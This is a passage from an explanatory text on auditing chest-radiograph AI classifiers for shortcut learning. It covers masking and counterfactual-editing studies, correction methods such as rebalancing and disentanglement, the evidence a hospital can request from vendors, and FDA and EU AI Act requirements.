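The number of reversed predictions also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a film that scores 0.49 is reversed by a slight increase, so the auditor should report the typical change in score as well. A plain patch is also a limited control because it has no lettering, and the model might react to any bright letters in that corner. Pasting in a marker of an unfamiliar design would test this. If it turned 120 films positive, the shortcut would be lettering in general, and replacing the hospital's markers would not help.

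*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) applied a similar control to real radiographs. The researchers blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn around a finding, then blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere. Their score is

net effect = share of answers that change with the finding hidden − share that change with another area hidden

If 30% of correct answers change in the first case and 10% in the second, the net effect is 0.20. A sound model should have a high score here, because the hidden area contains the disease. If the hidden area contained a suspected shortcut instead, a high score would suggest that the model relies on it. The control was imperfect because in 11 of the 452 cases the box was so wide that the rectangle in the corner overlapped it, by up to a quarter of the box's area.

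### Hiding the anatomy

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can hide the relevant anatomy and check whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth*, using 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection and five findings: cardiomegaly, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion. They trained networks with CheXNet's design on five versions of the images. One version was complete, two had the lungs blacked out, and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, the mask followed the outline of the lungs in one version and was a rectangle around them in the other.

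The networks could still classify films with the lungs hidden. Even with the whole rectangle blacked out, the lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks had found information in the remaining image beyond those three facts. A radiology resident did much worse than the networks, identifying only 2 of 35 findings on films with the lungs hidden. Both were on films where the mask followed the lung outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves visible.

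If a network trained on films with the lungs hidden can predict a label, the rest of the image contains information about that label, but a network trained on complete films may not use it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also used masked films to test the networks trained on complete films. For all five findings, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. On the lung-only films, the AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was near or below chance.

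This result is worrying, but masks can mislead in both directions. The ordinary networks may have failed partly because the masked images looked strange, as with the grey patches used in occlusion. Some real evidence also lies outside the lung outline, such as the heart's edges and fluid around the lungs. Performance recovered considerably when the researchers showed the whole rectangle instead of the outlined lungs.

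The mask's shape or size can also reveal the diagnosis. A rectangle hides the outline of the lungs but still shows how wide and tall they are. In the same paper's experiments with eye photographs, enlarging the mask for only one class raised a network's AUC to 1.0. An auditor can check for this by training a model on the masks alone. If that model predicts the disease, the masked films are not a fair test.

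Most of the information outside the lungs was useless at another hospital. On NIH films, the networks trained with the rectangle blacked out had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, but those trained on complete films also did poorly, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72. Sourget and colleagues present masking as a way to estimate the risk of a shortcut, which is fair, because good performance without the anatomy is a strong reason to look further but doesn't identify the feature responsible.

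### Generated counterfactual images

Pasting works for a marker, but nobody can paste in a realistic pleural effusion by hand. Researchers now make such edits with diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. To edit a film, the software adds some noise to it and then removes the noise step by step, guided by a text instruction. Adding more noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the patient's anatomy.

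*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing chest radiograph generator and image-editing software, without further training. A user supplies a film and an instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". In a test, the researchers requested eight conditions on each of 100 films with no reported abnormality. Two readers, who didn't know the instructions, each examined 400 of the edited images and judged 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, which the researchers then dropped. The readers saw no real films for comparison, so the 93% may be too high.

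Cooke and colleagues then tested four publicly available models, two of them foundation models. They added one condition at a time to normal films and measured how much each model's scores for the other conditions changed, in percentiles of its usual scores. Adding a lung mass raised the foundation model Ark+'s scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for predicting others, perhaps because sicker patients tend to have several.

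The conclusion is plausible, but the edits often changed more than the researchers intended. When prompted to add pulmonary oedema, RoentMod also produced an enlarged heart in 92% of images. A model that reports cardiomegaly in those images is correct, so the rise in its cardiomegaly score should not be counted as a shortcut. An enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images made for each of the other conditions. The researchers' use of the median change offers some protection, because an unrequested finding in fewer than half of the images should not move the median much if the model reads each image correctly.

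Changes that no reader can see are harder to deal with. Both foundation models tended to report oedema on the edited films, whatever condition the researchers had added. The models may have learned a shortcut, or the generator may leave a faint haze that resembles oedema. The stress test can't distinguish these explanations, because it compared edited films with untouched originals. It would help to run a control edit, in which the same films pass through the generator with an instruction to keep them normal, and subtract its effect. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that invisible changes could affect the results.

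An auditor can also subtract the original film from the edited one to see whether anything changed far from the intended place. Radiologists can label every finding on a mixture of real and edited films, instead of checking only for the requested one. An editing tool can also restrict changes to a marked area. According to Cooke and colleagues, an earlier tool, RadEdit, does this but needs a mask for every image. For a simple feature such as a marker, editing by hand is still the cleaner test, as in the COVID-19 audit.

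### Physicians who interpret the changes

With RoentMod, the auditor chooses what to change in an image. A generator can also use the model under audit to produce versions of a patient's image that receive a higher or lower score. A physician then compares the versions and describes what differs. This lets the physician find a possible shortcut that nobody had suspected, and a medical description of the change is more useful than a coloured area on a heat map.

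DeGrave, Cai and colleagues developed this approach for skin images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. In the published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), dermatologists interpreted generated images from classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, expects the approach to carry over to radiology. That seems reasonable for side markers, tubes and patient positioning, but a study of dermatologists interpreting skin images does not show that radiologists can describe the faint changes in a chest film.

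Researchers do not yet know how useful clinicians find such images, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves the question to future work. Even a clear description of the images only suggests a possible shortcut. If a physician notices that the higher-scoring versions have a brighter image border and slightly cloudier lungs, someone still has to edit each feature separately to test whether it affects the model's score.

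Auditors should also test the audit method. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) does this with classifiers trained to detect one known concept, which the audit should find, and a classifier trained on shuffled labels, for which it should find nothing. A radiology team could do the same with one model deliberately trained to detect drains and another trained on shuffled labels. If the editing method can't distinguish these two models, its results on a commercial product are weak evidence.

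### Rebalancing and separating features

Once the auditor has confirmed a shortcut, the simplest correction is to weaken the spurious correlation in the training data. Suppose that in 1,000 training films, 475 show women with an effusion, 475 show men without one, and the other two combinations have 25 films each. If training draws each film from the two small groups 19 times as often, all four groups count equally, and a patient's sex no longer predicts the label.

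Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared this correction with several others. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert films in which 95% of patients followed a pattern linking effusion to sex. They then tested the networks on ordinary CheXpert test films and on a selection with the pattern reversed, where a model relying on sex would do badly.

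Feature disentanglement divides the network's learned features into one set for the diagnosis, z₁, and another for the confounder, z₂, which here is sex. Training minimises

classification error + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ in how they measure dependence. Distance correlation, for example, is zero only if the two sets are statistically independent. Mutual information measures how much one set reveals about the other. Adversarial training works differently: a second classifier tries to predict sex from the features, while the network learns to make it fail.

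| Correction | AUC, ordinary test films | AUC, pattern reversed | Accuracy of predicting sex from the diagnostic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

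When the pattern was reversed, the uncorrected model's AUC was 0.46, worse than chance. Rebalancing alone raised it to 0.84. Müller and Berens conclude that adding disentanglement to rebalancing improves results, but on radiographs it raised the AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The gain was larger on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, where the combination reached 0.98 and rebalancing alone 0.90. For a chest model with a known confounder, rebalancing is the sensible method to try first.

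Guessing a patient's sex would be right 50% of the time, so the last column shows that rebalancing left considerable information about sex in the diagnostic features, while the best disentanglement methods removed nearly all of it. This doesn't prove that the rebalanced model still relied on sex, since a network can encode information without using it. The remaining information may still matter if a hospital retrains the final layer on its own patients and the old correlation is present in their films.

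Both approaches need a label for the confounder on every training film. Rebalancing also needs films that break the pattern, and the COVID-19 collections had none. If there are very few, the model may memorise them. An auditor can check for this by testing the corrected model on new patients from the same small groups.

### Training with edited films

Generated images can supply the missing exceptions. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on 65,315 real NIH films and 136,000 synthetic ones. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of an existing network trained only on real NIH films when tested on new NIH films and on films from the Boston collection that had supplied the generator's training images. On external films, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings.

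The gains on real films are good evidence that the synthetic ones helped, though the two networks differed in more than their training images. After the correction, the network also responded much less to unrelated findings in the same stress test. That result is less convincing because the same generator produced both the training images and the test images, so the network may have learned to allow for the traces that generator leaves. Images from a different generator, or from real patients with unusual combinations of findings, would provide a fairer test.

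The correction also introduced a new error. Each synthetic film had only one requested finding, so the network learned to score a finding too low when another was present. An elderly patient with heart failure may well have an enlarged heart, oedema and an effusion at once, and for such patients the new error could be worse than the original shortcut. Cooke and colleagues suggest generating films with several findings.

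### Guiding the explanation

A developer can also penalise a model for having its explanation in the wrong place. This suits Attri-Net, which calculates its score from its own map. Sun and colleagues added a guidance term to the training objective:

guidance loss = 1 − attribution inside the permitted area / total attribution

If 70% of the attribution falls inside the permitted area, the loss is 0.3. Radiologists' boxes around the disease can define this area. Few collections have a box for every film, so the researchers also combined the boxes from other patients with the same disease into one larger area.

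The correction was tested on the model that had learned to use the text "CXR-ROOM1" as a sign of cardiomegaly. The model was guided to use the centre of the film. In the average map, text fell from 74.7% to 0.2% of the top 10% of pixels and was no longer visible.

In separate experiments without planted text, guidance reduced the AUC from 0.873 to 0.848 on CheXpert and from 0.779 to 0.774 on NIH films. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided models had been using features irrelevant to the disease. If so, the loss would be acceptable, but a badly drawn area could also have excluded useful evidence. On the Hanoi films, where every image had its own annotations, the AUC was 0.789 without guidance, 0.782 with individual boxes and 0.773 with the combined areas. The smaller loss with individual boxes fits the second explanation at least in part.

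### Penalising reliance on a drain feature

Fel and colleagues tried to correct a model when drains and pneumothoraces always occurred together in their training films. They left the image network unchanged and trained only the final weighted sum that produces the diagnosis.

To find the drain, the researchers used the features from their sparse autoencoder. One language-model agent looked for features that marked tubes, drains or lines and kept 24. Another looked for features that were not evidence of a pneumothorax and kept 38, including those for ECG leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used these features to sort another 600 films into those that seemed to show the shortcut and those that didn't, then calculated the direction in which the learned features differed between the two groups. During training, they added a penalty on the square of the diagnosis's dependence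 on that direction.

For example, suppose a drain moves the learned features two units in this direction, and each unit adds 1.5 to the sum for pneumothorax. If a drain appeared on a film with a sum of −1 and a score of 0.27, the sum would rise to 2 and the score to 0.88. If the penalty reduced the effect to 0.1 per unit, the sum would rise only to −0.8 and the score to 0.31.

The researchers judged the result by accuracy in the worst of four groups, defined by whether a pneumothorax and a drain were present. This accuracy was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% when they trained the same final layer on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the result from balanced data when they used features chosen by the agents and eight directions instead of one.

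This is promising for shortcuts that nobody has labelled, but the experiment still made some use of drain labels. The 600 films were balanced by drain status, and the researchers chose their settings by accuracy in groups defined by drains. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so 56% corresponds to about 14 correct diagnoses, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 73%. Small differences from the balanced result therefore mean little. Even a model that matched that result would misdiagnose almost half of the patients in one group, which no hospital should accept for a potentially fatal condition.

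### Whether a cleaner heat map is enough

A model may still rely on a shortcut after its heat map stops colouring the marker. Attri-Net's guidance penalises attribution over the text, but the generator that draws the map still receives the whole film. The generator could detect the text in the corner and draw a stronger signal over the heart in response. The diagnosis would then still depend on the text, even though the map no longer highlighted it. Sun and colleagues measured the correction only on the map, so their result can't rule this out.

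Grad-CAM has a related weakness, because a cell in its heat map that lies over the lung can depend on pixels far outside the lung. Once a developer has trained a model to produce a certain kind of map, that map is no longer an independent check on the model.

Chapagai and colleagues did not test a correction, but their results also give little reason to trust a heat map just because it stays on the anatomy. At NIH, 63.6% of the findings their convolutional network reported were false alarms. Among the half of those findings with the most attribution on the chest, 64.8% were false alarms.

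In the invented audit, the auditor tests the correction by pasting the marker into 200 new films. If the marker still turns 96 of them positive, the correction has failed, even if the heat map looks good. If the marker turns 12 positive and the neutral patch turns 9, the difference is 0.015, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The auditor can then say that the marker's effect has largely disappeared, but not that it is exactly zero. The auditor also needs to repeat the subgroup and external tests, because a model that can no longer use the marker may rely more on the scanner's image processing.

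### Evidence to request from a vendor

A hospital rarely receives the training data or the model's weights, but it can ask for the results of these tests. It should ask for counts as well as percentages, since "90% sensitivity" might mean 9 of 10 patients.

| Request | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Sources of the training films and labels, with disease rates by hospital, scanner, department and device | All the diseased patients come from one source |
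| Accuracy for patients who break the likely patterns, such as untreated pneumothorax | The vendor reports only an overall AUC |
| An external test at the product's actual threshold | The test hospital also supplied training films, or the vendor chose the threshold after seeing the results |
| Edit tests with a control edit, including the altered images | The only evidence is a set of heat maps |
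| Results before and after any correction, for every subgroup | One group improved and the vendor left out the others |
| A reader study that reports correct and wrong advice separately | All the advice was correct |
| A plan for monitoring the product and retesting it after updates | The evidence describes an earlier version |

A threshold chosen at one hospital can fail at another even when the AUC remains high. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from NIH to Stanford, its AUC for oedema stayed above 0.82, but its sensitivity at the NIH threshold fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network still ranked patients fairly well but missed almost everyone with oedema. A vendor who reported only the AUC would have hidden this failure, which a hospital could find in an afternoon by testing the network on its own films.

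The hospital should therefore test the software locally before routine use, running it in the background while radiologists work as usual. The test needs to include enough of the patients who matter most, such as those with untreated pneumothoraces. If the software finds 40 of 50 such cases, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a serious failure, but not to choose between two good products. If the vendor won't allow altered images, the hospital can still compare the software's results in patients with and without drains, or on films from different scanners.

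### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. US law exempts some clinical decision-support software, but not software that analyses medical images, even if a physician reviews every result.

FDA guidance recommends transparency without prescribing a type of explanation. The guiding principles on transparency that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 advise manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance, limitations and, where available, its logic. A January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, also recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance in relevant subgroups, and explain known limitations to users. The agency's 2021 principles on good machine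 learning practice call for attention to how well the physician and the software perform together.

None of these documents requires a heat map or sets a compliance date. FDA guidance makes recommendations that are not legally binding, and a draft is not yet the agency's final position. The binding duties come from device law and the conditions of the FDA's authorisation for a particular product.

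The EU AI Act will classify AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. This covers most diagnostic imaging software. Article 13 will require developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 14 will require a design that lets people oversee the system, recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 will require hospitals and other organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

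These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, including medical devices. Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation continues to govern imaging software. Products already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hospital that wants this evidence now should require it in the purchase contract.
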